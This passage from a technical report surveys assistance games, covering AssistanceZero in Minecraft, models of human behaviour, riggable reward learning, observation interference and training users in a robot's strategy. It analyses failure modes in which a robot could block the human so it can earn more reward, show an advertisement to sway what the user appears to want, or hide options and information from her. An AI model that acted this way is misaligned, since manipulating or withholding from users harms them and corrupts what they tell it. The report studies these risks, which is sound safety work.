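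A robot trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built none of the house, and the best of many PPO variants built 7 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy, since it also depends on the human's actions and on a goal that the robot can't see. Early in training most of the robot's blocks were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The best variant rewarded the robot only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the robot could earn more reward by preventing the human from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

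### Search with a learned guess at the goal

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess better than any human. AlphaZero chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and explores the promising ones most. The search requires the next state and reward for each action. In an assistance POMDP, both are unknown, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on $\theta$.

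AssistanceZero trains a neural network to fill both gaps. The network reads the history $h$ of states and actions and produces four outputs:

- how promising each robot action looks;
- the total reward to expect from here on;
- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the human might take next.

During the search, the program tries a robot action, draws a human action from the predictions, and estimates the reward by averaging over possible goals:

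$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h').$$

Here $h'$ is the history with the new actions added, so the estimate accounts for the human's new action. The program does not have to list $10^{400}$ houses, because the reward for a block depends only on what belongs in that location. If the network assigns a 70 percent probability to a location holding wood and 30 percent to it staying empty, placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

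The robot trains in simulated episodes with a model of the human. The blueprint and the human's actions are available in simulation, so training can directly correct the robot's predictions of both. PPO had to learn to predict and to act from the reward alone.

In a first test, the simulated human working alone built 71 percent of the house in 200 actions. With the AssistanceZero robot, the pair built 80 percent, and the human took 158 actions. The robot built 27 percent of the house. Without a memory in its network, the robot contributed nothing, presumably because the half-built house doesn't show all the evidence about the goal. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the search mattered only during training.

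### Eight models of the human

The quality of the human model the robot trains with limits how good the robot can be. To build that model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 episodes. In half of the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint.

They compared eight models. Two were trained only to maximize reward, using PPO and AlphaZero. Three used behavior cloning, which learns to predict the next action from recordings. One learned from the solo episodes, one from the episodes with a helper, and one from both. The last three used piKL, which runs a tree search starting from the cloned model's predictions to find actions that are both useful and typical of people.

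The prediction error in the table is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action a person took. Lower is better. The last three columns show how much of the house each model had built by itself after a given time.

| Model | Error, person alone | Error, person with helper | 3 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
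| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Cloning, solo data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| Cloning, helper data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Cloning, all data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, helper data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

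The models that only maximize reward predicted people very badly. The game has over 20,000 possible actions, so a model that considered them all equally likely would score about 9.9 (assuming the standard natural logarithms). The PPO model did worse than that because it was confident in wrong predictions. This was partly because it built in three minutes what took people about ten. Another reason is probably that a house can be built in many different orders for the same total reward, so a trained policy learns an order of its own while people follow their habits.

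This matters for the methods in earlier sections because Laidlaw and colleagues trained the PPO model with a bonus for randomness that makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational human makes mistakes but has no habits, and habits may account for most of what a robot needs to predict when many actions are equally good.

The cloned models predicted people best, but built too slowly. A small error puts a cloned model in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it makes more errors. piKL fixes this with a setting for how closely the search follows the cloned model. At a loose setting, piKL built 39 percent of the house in three minutes and predicted people less well. At a tight setting, it predicted people slightly better than the version in the table did, but built more slowly than people did. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a setting in between, which nearly matched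 people's pace.

They then trained a robot with each of the eight models and tested each robot with all eight. The robots trained with piKL humans did best overall, and those trained with reward-maximizing humans did worst. The researchers kept the robot trained with piKL on all the data, although the cloned model trained on the same data predicted people better. This choice was sensible, since Milli and Dragan proved that a better predictor can be worse at inferring goals. But every partner in this test was simulated and three of the eight used piKL, so the test may have favored robots trained with piKL.

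When piKL searches for the human's next action, it assumes that the robot will do nothing, so it plans as a literal human would. It could pick up signs of teaching only through the model cloned from the recordings. Those recordings included nine episodes with a helper, who was the same person each time.

### Results in simulation and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the finished robot with two that never planned against a human model. One learned to predict the human's next action without seeing the blueprint and acted when it was confident, much as coding tools complete a programmer's text. The other started from this one and then learned to imitate the human helper, a method called supervised fine-tuning. All three worked with the piKL human:

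| Robot | House completed | Human's actions | Built by robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates the helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero reduced the human's work by 27 percent, but it had the advantage of being trained and tested with the same human model. The imitating robot had only nine episodes of expert help to learn from, though the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings. The comparison shows that planning makes better use of a few recordings when a simulator is available, but it didn't test imitation with plenty of expert data.

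The human study avoids the first of these problems. Sixteen people each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitating robot, with the AssistanceZero robot and with a human expert. They rated the AssistanceZero robot's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating robot and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < .05, one-sided). Many liked how the AssistanceZero robot learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the robot removed the others. A literal robot can learn this way, since someone who only wants the house finished would also break a wrong block.

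Nobody told the participants anything about the robots, not even whether they differed, so the study tested users who didn't know the robot's strategy. The robot still helped them, which is the best evidence so far that designers can do without the optimal joint policy assumption. But the study had no group who knew the strategy and no robot designed for such users, so it doesn't show how much was gained by dropping the assumption, or how much better users would have done if they had known the strategy.

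### Users who learn the robot's habits

Each participant worked with each robot only once. With more practice, someone might notice that the robot finishes whatever she outlines, and start placing only the corners of each wall. The piKL human plans as if the robot were idle, so it never deliberately leaves the rest of a wall to the robot. A robot trained with it may or may not recognize the corners as an outline, since its training included no users who expected it to do so.

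Designers could record people working with the new robot, refit the model and retrain the robot. This is the alternating search for best responses described earlier in the report, except that real users provide the human's responses, and it can also get stuck on an inferior pair of policies. Alternatively, designers could include the user's experience in the hidden state, so that the robot infers whether it is working with a beginner. The problem is still a POMDP, but this approach requires data on how people change with practice, which 18 episodes can't provide.

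The formal setup of *AssistanceZero* also leaves out part of what a teacher needs, because the human's policy can depend only on the state and $\theta$, not on the robot's belief. Laidlaw and colleagues choose this form for simplicity. They also say that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) proved that some optimal human policy has this form, but the 2016 paper doesn't prove that. In the optimal pair of policies in its Corollary 1, the human's action also depends on the robot's belief.

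A small game shows the difference. A user wants a red or a blue object, with equal odds. In each of two rounds, she either does her own work, which earns 1 point, or presses a button, which earns nothing. After either action, the robot hands her an object, which earns 10 points if it is the right one. The state never changes. The best plan is for her to press the button in the first round if she wants blue, and to work otherwise. The robot then knows what she wants, so she can work in the second round either way. The average total is 21.5 points. If her action can depend only on the state and her goal, she has to do the same thing in both rounds. She then presses twice when she wants blue, and the average falls to 21.

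A teacher like this can't stop once the robot has understood, or try again because it has misunderstood. Including the current time step in the state would fix the problem in this game, but not in a game where chance decides when she gets to signal.

The mistake probably did little harm in Minecraft. Blocks stay where the players put them, so the state records much of what the robot has seen. The cloned models also had memory, and they predicted people better than a policy without it. Using the simpler definition in a task where the state records less of what the robot has seen would unintentionally rule out much of teaching.

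### When the robot can change what the human does

A robot that takes human behavior as given also takes as given how people respond to manipulation. Stuart Armstrong raised this problem soon after the 2016 paper, in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), objecting that the robot's actions can influence what it seems to learn about the human's goal.

Suppose the robot can trick the user into pursuing a different goal, and its model predicts her behavior perfectly with and without the trick. Her behavior still fits two explanations. She may want what she wanted before, and the trick makes her act against her own interests. Or her goal may really depend on whether the robot plays the trick, in which case the robot can choose whichever goal is easier to satisfy. Mindermann and Armstrong proved more generally in 2018 that a person's policy does not determine what she wants and how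 she plans, even if we observe her in any number of environments. For example, someone who always takes the blue object may like blue and choose well, or like red and choose as badly as possible.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. A user is equally likely to want a red object, worth 10 to her, or a blue one, worth 6, and the wrong object is worth nothing. She points at one, and the robot then chooses which to hand her. She normally has a 90 percent chance of pointing at the one she wants. After an advertisement for red, she has a 90 percent chance of pointing at red, whichever she wants. The robot predicts this correctly, but still interprets her pointing as a 90 percent reliable sign of what she wants.

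| | Reward the robot expects | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|
| No advertisement | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Advertisement | 8.6 | 4.8 |

The robot therefore shows the advertisement. If it interpreted her with the same model it uses to predict her, it would know that it would learn nothing from her pointing after the advertisement. It would then expect only 5 from showing the advertisement, so it would not show it.

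The assistance POMDP requires this consistency because it uses the same $\pi_H$ to predict the human's actions and to infer the goal by Bayes' rule. AssistanceZero has separate outputs for the goal and the human's next action, but both are trained on the same episodes, in which the blueprint is known. The two outputs could become inconsistent if designers later updated the action predictions with data from real users, whose goals nobody has recorded.

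*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives formal conditions for avoiding such problems. A learning process is riggable if the robot's actions can shift what it will conclude on average. The advertisement does this by raising the robot's average belief in red from 0.5 to 0.82. A robot with a riggable process may even accept a loss under every possible goal to push its learning in the direction it prefers. Ruling out riggable processes isn't enough, because a robot could get people who want red to point at blue and people who want blue to point at red. Its average belief would stay at 0.5 while it misread nearly everyone. The stronger condition is that the robot cannot influence the learning process at all, so that learning only reveals a fact that was already settled. According to the paper, this is hard to specify. For example, if the robot learns by asking a parent, someone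 has to define "asking" and "parent".

In an assistance game, $\theta$ is fixed before the first move, so a robot with an accurate human model meets the stronger condition. The robot loses this protection if its model is wrong about how people respond to pressure, and ordinary recordings may contain few examples of people responding to pressure.

The user in the example knows exactly which object she wants, so we can't excuse the robot's failure to work it out by saying that she doesn't know either. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study people who don't yet know what they like and learn it from the rewards they receive. They point out that a robot can fail with such people if it assumes that their choices are close to optimal.

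### Reasons to hide information

In the games so far, both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, drop this condition and ask whether a robot that shares the human's goal would ever hide something from her. They define an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give her more information. Whether the robot would interfere depends on the kind of human it works with.

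If the human plays her part of an optimal pair of policies, the robot sometimes needs to interfere when it has information she lacks, but never otherwise. In one example, a user asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The robot can see which versions work with her other software, but it can tell her only by deleting the incompatible ones from the list. She then installs any version that is left.

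Whether the robot has hidden anything depends on what the human knows about its strategy. If she knows that it deletes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one. If she doesn't know this, she can't rule out that it deleted versions at random, and she may wrongly conclude that the missing ones don't exist. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's policy as a whole does not interfere, provided the human understands it. More generally, they show that she can form accurate beliefs about the world if she knows the robot's policy, even when the robot hides things. This result relies on the same assumption as the optimal joint policy.

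A human who simply picks what she likes best gives the robot a different reason to interfere. Suppose she must choose between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The robot will later choose for her, so it has to learn whether she prefers such machines or ones with graphics chips. Her choice between two similar machines won't reveal this, so the robot's best response is to make one of them look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. Under an optimal joint policy, she could signal her preference by choosing the first computer for "graphics" and the second for "ordinary", but nobody would do that without agreeing on it beforehand.

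In theory, two-way communication removes both of these reasons, but Emmons and colleagues caution that talking takes time and that the two sides may not understand each other.

Their last reason comes from Boltzmann-rational mistakes. A user must choose between two command options. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal odds. The full manual tells her which option is better and by how much. A summary tells her only which is better, so its expected value is 4. With $\beta = 1$, the expected rewards are

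$$\text{summary: } 4\cdot\frac{e^4}{e^4+1} \approx 3.93, \qquad \text{manual: } \frac12\left(\frac{e}{e+1} + \frac{7e^7}{e^7+1}\right) \approx 3.86.$$

The robot should therefore withhold the manual. The human does worse with it because she sometimes learns from it that little is at stake, which makes a Boltzmann-rational human careless. Emmons and colleagues offer the intuition that a long manual is easier to misread, but the formula does not include the manual's length.

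The result also reverses for a more careless user. By the same formula, a user with $\beta$ below about 0.77 does better with the manual, because it makes her careful when the difference is 7. A designer who estimates $\beta$ poorly could build a robot that withholds the manual from users it would help.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. A product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the robot sees the second for only some of them. The robot can hide products before she chooses. When she chose almost at random, the robot did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for her. As she became more rational, hiding that many lost more value than it gained.

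If a robot that sees two of the second numbers hides all but the most promising product, the user gets 1.21 on average. If it hides nothing, a user who chooses at random gets 1.00 on average and a perfectly careful one gets 1.33. So a robot that wrongly assumes its users choose at random would hide products from people who would have chosen better themselves. AssistanceZero's human model could have similar errors, but its robot could not hide anything because the Minecraft players see the whole grid.

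### Assistance games with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a chatbot this way. The actions would be messages, and $\theta$ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed the task. For a coding assistant, $\theta$ could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user, so the chatbot would gain from finding bugs that the user misses. They expect such a chatbot to ask more questions than current ones do, because it would plan over a whole conversation without knowing the goal.

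They haven't built this, and their results suggest that the outcome would depend heavily on the simulated user. If designers used the same language model for the user and the robot, the two might, as in self-play, share conventions that real people lack.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) replaces the fixed set of goals with goals written in ordinary language, which can change during a conversation. In three test domains, agents that kept an explicit record of the user's likely goals followed her preferences better than agents that relied on the conversation alone. People can also read the record to check the agent's inferences about their goals, which is hard to do when those inferences are stored in a neural network.

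It is less clear how well language models infer goals from actions. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), a model is given a human's plan and some of the conditions in her goal, and must infer the rest. For instance, it may be told that she wants block 5 on block 1, and have to infer that she also wants block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in her hand. In a test domain called Rovers, the best model, Qwen, identified 88 percent of all the conditions and 75 percent of the hidden ones. It could still get many whole goals wrong. If a goal had three conditions and the model identified each with an independent probability of 88 percent, it would get the complete goal only 68 percent of the time. Such errors would matter in the first section's kitchen, where a robot that gets one ingredient wrong earns nothing.

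*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) tries to avoid inferring the user's goal. It trains a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment, meaning her ability to bring about the changes she wants, and to leave important decisions to her. The training uses only existing text and no human ratings. In a study with 18 participants, people preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time (p = .015). It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a larger share of them. Simulated programmers solved nearly three times as many hard problems with it as with an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning. An assistant that stops at each important decision has less need to interpret the user's actions, so it probably matters less whether she knows how it would interpret them. But she has to make those decisions herself, including ones that a robot with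 a good model of her could have made correctly.

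## Informing and training users so that they know the robot's strategy

A designer can teach people the robot's strategy instead of planning for people who don't know it. This idea goes back to the start of this research, when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected users to become better teachers with experience and thought that joint policies might help train them. Milli and Dragan suggested helping the human become more pedagogic, and added that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach. Neither team tried to train users.

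### Announcing the strategy first

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it and responds. If the robot leads and the human always finds her best response, the robot can do no better than commit to its half of the optimal joint policy:

$$\max_{\pi^R}\Big[\max_{\pi^H} J(\pi^H,\pi^R)\Big] = \max_{(\pi^H,\,\pi^R)} J(\pi^H,\pi^R).$$

Choosing the robot's policy first and the human's second covers the same policy pairs as choosing both at once. Announcing the robot's policy also settles which convention to use. In the paperclip and staple game, a robot using the reversed code averages 68.28 if it announces the code and the human responds optimally, compared with 24.80 if she expects the natural code. Announcing the natural code to a literal user gains only 0.27. An announcement therefore helps most when the convention is arbitrary.

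*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies a robot that repeatedly commits to a new policy while it learns the reward function. In the main example, the two players move a cart through a 7 × 7 grid to collect three rewards, and only the human knows where the rewards are. Each cell has four doors. At every step the robot unlocks two of them and the human picks a direction. The robot's policy for an episode is therefore in effect a maze, which the human sees before she starts. The robot watches her route, revises its estimate of the rewards and announces another maze.

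The human has to know what the robot will do in every cell she might reach, but not how it learns. In each episode she earns as much as she can in the current maze. This requires much less of her than the optimal joint policy, since she doesn't have to track the robot's belief. But she also never teaches the robot by giving up reward now to get a better maze later. The robot makes up for this by varying the maze, because a route that looks ambiguous in one maze may be revealing in another. In simulations, it did much better after a few episodes than a robot that learned from her behavior in a single maze.

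### When the follower makes mistakes

The result about the robot's half of the joint policy no longer holds if the human responds imperfectly. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that with a Boltzmann-rational follower there may be no policy that is best from every state. Their counterexample works like the earlier calculation, in which a robot's willingness to fix a mistake made the mistake more common. Such a robot would gain by announcing that it won't help and then helping anyway, at least until users stop believing its announcements.

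They prove the same for an ε-greedy human, who in their model ignores her own future mistakes when she plans. Here is a version with invented numbers. A safe route earns 1. A shortcut behind a locked door earns 2 if she makes no mistake there and loses 37 if she does, and she takes the wrong action 5 percent of the time. The shortcut is really worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 37 = 0.05, but she expects 2. If the robot announces that it will unlock the door, she heads for the shortcut and averages about 0.10. If it announces that the door will stay locked, she averages 0.95. (In Malik and colleagues' model she would foresee her mistakes and take the safe route anyway.)

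In both examples, telling the user about something helpful makes her do worse. A description of what a robot can do should therefore include how often people make mistakes when they rely on it.

Kleine Büning and colleagues also give approximate planning methods that keep two sets of values, one for the reward the human expects and one for the reward the pair will actually get. In simulations, these methods did better than the robot's half of the optimal joint policy. The advantage was largest at low $\beta$ and almost disappeared at $\beta = 20$. But every simulated human knew the robot's policy exactly. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave for future work the more realistic case where the human sees only the robot's actions.

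### Describing how the robot interprets people

Few robots have a strategy that can be shown on a map, so designers have to summarize it. The music player experiment showed that a sentence or two about an algorithm can change how people use it. Designers also need to know whether the change brings people's behavior closer to what the algorithm assumes.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two pieces of behavior, and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, using an assumption about how they choose. The usual assumption is that they prefer the piece with the higher partial return, which is the reward collected during that piece. Another is that they prefer the piece with less regret, which is the one that departs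 less from the best possible behavior.

Partial return and regret can rank two paths differently. In the experiment's delivery game, the reward is −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the goal. Suppose one path goes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, while another goes three moves straight towards the goal without reaching it. The first has the higher partial return, −2 against −3. But it leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal than the second does, so even after counting the coin its regret is 5, while the second's is 0. If someone chooses by regret and the algorithm assumes she chooses by partial return, it will misinterpret her choice.

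The researchers taught everyone the rewards and then tried several ways of influencing how people compared paths. They aimed to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

In the first experiment, with 39 to 43 people per group, people saw each path's partial return or regret but were not told to use it. Showing either number moved their choices significantly towards what the matching assumption predicts (p < .01), and the reward functions learned from those choices generally led to good behavior more often. A real system couldn't do this, because it would need to know the reward function already.

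In the second experiment, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practiced with feedback (10 people per group), a method that designers could apply. Again, both groups moved significantly towards the assumption they had learned (p < .01). Training in regret also improved the learned reward functions, but training in partial return gave comparatively poor ones. As the example above suggests, this may be because someone who strictly follows partial return prefers the path that leads away from the goal, so her answers may reveal little about the 50 points. Before training users to fit an algorithm's assumption, a designer should check that users can communicate what matters under that assumption.

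People trained in the delivery game were then asked to judge paths in an unfamiliar spaceship game. Training in partial return still affected their judgments, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. The result fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion about simple robots, though partial return, the simpler rule, also produced poorer reward functions in the original game.

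The quickest method was to reword the question people answered about each pair of paths. This also brought their choices closer to either assumption, but the effect was significant only for some assumptions in some settings. Rewording takes users almost no time, so it is worth trying before a training course.

### Showing what the robot has inferred

A robot can also display its conclusions and let the user correct them, even if she doesn't know how it reached them. This solves the button problem, where the robot could never learn from presses alone which code she was using. If she presses blue and the screen shows a red object, she can select the one she meant, and the robot learns both her goal and what blue means to her. With five buttons and five objects, the robot needs at most four such corrections to learn her whole code.

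The grass example shows when a display is worth the user's time. With a literal user, the pragmatic robot wrongly concludes on a quarter of trips that grass is forbidden, which lowers the reward by 3 each time. If she corrects the robot whenever the display shows this conclusion, the average reward rises from 0.75 to 1.5. Suppose reading the display lowers the reward by $r$ on every trip and each correction lowers it by $k$. The display is then worthwhile if $r + k/4 < 0.75$. A pedagogic user would still have to read the display but would gain nothing from it, because this robot never misinterprets her.

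*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) applied the idea to a chatbot. In a study with 19 participants, one version of the interface showed the chatbot's guesses about the user's demographics, and another also let her change those guesses and regenerate the answer. Most participants had backgrounds in science or technology, so they may have found the display easier to use than other people would. The guesses were also about who the user was rather than what she wanted, so a user who corrected her age still wouldn't know how the chatbot would interpret her next request.

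Some displays inform users better than others. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used a question-answering game to study whether people learn what errors a translation system tends to make. Showing them a transcription of the speech helped them understand the system, but highlighting possible errors in the translation encouraged them to rely on it too much. A user can check the transcription against what the speaker said, but when errors are highlighted, she may assume that the rest of the translation is correct.

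The same study found that fluent and intermediate speakers of the source language got steadily better at understanding the system, while people with only basic knowledge struggled. A display is therefore least helpful to people who can't tell when it is wrong. This would be a serious problem for the users in Chan and colleagues' work, who are still discovering what they like.

### Actions that reveal the robot's plan

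A robot can reveal its plan through its movements too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their instructive human with the robot in Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), which moves to communicate its intention. That robot uses a model of how an observer interprets movements to choose the one from which she is most likely to infer the right goal. In the kitchen, a robot that starts with meat reveals nothing about which dish it expects, because both dishes need meat. Starting with tomatoes would show the cook that it expects soup, but would ruin the sandwich if the robot were wrong.

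It is safer for the robot to demonstrate its code before the task begins. If there are two buttons, it could press the blue one and pick up the object it associates with blue. Without the demonstration, a user who guesses has a 50 percent chance of one failed fetch, after which she can switch to the other code. If the demonstration takes one turn, it is worthwhile only if a failed fetch is worse than losing two turns, which could easily be true if the robot cuts or lifts things.

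The designer still needs a model of the user, because the robot has to predict how she will interpret its movements. If that model is wrong, a movement meant to inform her may look strange, and she may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Practice with feedback

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, trained novices to teach a small robot arm by scoring its movements. Participants used a slider to score eight movements, the fewest from which the learning algorithm could work out a policy. Twenty people did the same series of exercises, in which the movements varied first in direction, then in distance from the target and then in size. Half of them also saw the ideal score next to their own.

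For the skill they had practiced, the guided group's scoring errors fell by 83 percent and the robot's movement errors by 89 percent (p = .013). The other group did not improve significantly, so practice alone wasn't enough. On a second skill that nobody had practiced, the guided group's scoring errors fell significantly, by 64 percent. The abstract reports a 70 percent improvement in the robot's performance on this skill, but the change was not significant (p = .27). Sun and colleagues suggest that several policies for this skill earn the same reward, which makes the robot's movements a poor measure of the teaching.

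What the participants learned is less clear. The ideal score didn't depend on whether the arm moved towards the target, and in one exercise a large movement that reached the target got the lowest score. The objective penalized large movements to keep the motion smooth and protect the robot. A novice couldn't have guessed this, so some of the improvement probably came from learning what the experimenters wanted. In an assistance game only the human knows $\theta$, and training that changes her goal to suit the robot would defeat the purpose of the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments avoid most of this problem because every group learned the same rewards first.

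Another ten participants learned to demonstrate the right movements instead of scoring them. Their robots were more accurate over short runs, up to 279 time steps on the practiced skill and 69 on the other, but less accurate over longer ones. The better teaching method may therefore depend on the task as well as on what people find easy.

There is less evidence for language-model assistants. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found that people who thought aloud while solving puzzles with an assistant did better on later puzzles without it. This is only a correlation, and the study did not test whether participants understood how the assistant interpreted them.

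### Keeping the strategy stable

Anything users learn about a robot's strategy can become wrong if the designer later changes how the robot interprets what they do. The robot can keep learning about a user without causing this problem, because learning changes its belief about her but not how it interprets her actions.

Tests with new users may not detect a change in the robot's strategy. In the paperclip game, literal users average 69.00 however the robot replies to "one of each". But if an update changes that reply from a mixed batch to 90 staples, the average for users who learned the old reply falls from 69.27 to 68.73, which is worse than if they had never learned the strategy.

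Designers can catch this with a form of cross-play in which they test each new robot with users trained on the old one, or with a simulated human who plays the best response to the old one. If the new strategy is better but the old users do worse with it, they have to relearn. An update that gains each user $d$ per use but loses her $c$ through relearning is worthwhile only if she will use the robot more than $c/d$ times before the next change. Kleine Büning and colleagues' robot can change its policy in every episode because each new maze comes with a complete map.

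### Whether to inform users or model them as they are

Training takes time, and some people will skip it or forget it. Let $q$ be the share of users who learn the strategy, $c$ the cost of training each user, measured in reward, and $n$ the number of times she uses the robot before she stops or its strategy changes. Let $A$ be what a pair gains per use if the user learns the strategy and has a robot built for informed users. Let $B$ be what it loses per use if she doesn't learn but has that robot anyway. Both compare with an uninformed user whose robot is built for her. Training is worthwhile if

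$$n\,\big[qA - (1-q)B\big] > c.$$

In the grass example, suppose a course teaches people to be pedagogic and the designer installs the pragmatic robot. Then $A$ is 0.5 and $B$ is 0.25. If the course carries a one-time penalty of 2 and 60 percent of users learn from it, it makes up for the penalty after 10 trips. If 40 percent learn, it takes 40 trips. If a third or fewer learn, it never makes up for the penalty.

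Higher stakes raise both $A$ and $B$, so fewer uses are needed. If $A$ and $B$ rise in proportion, the share of users who must learn stays the same. The designer can get more users to learn by making training a condition of use, which would be reasonable for a dangerous machine such as a surgical robot but not for a coffee machine.

Informing users is more valuable when they vary, because one model of uninformed people fits a varied group badly. But a varied group also includes more people who won't learn, like those with basic language skills in the translation study. In that case, the designer can keep the robot built for uninformed users and offer the information to anyone who wants it. This makes $B$ zero, although $A$ is usually smaller too. In Malik and colleagues' simulated kitchen, teaching helped a great deal even with the literal robot, but in the grass example it didn't help.

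When people use the robot only occasionally or differ widely from one another, the designer should therefore model how they actually behave, label any arbitrary controls, and let users correct the robot's conclusions when a mistake would be worse than the trouble of checking. Training is the better choice when people use the robot often or mistakes are serious, provided that most of them will complete it and the strategy will stay the same long enough to make the training worthwhile.
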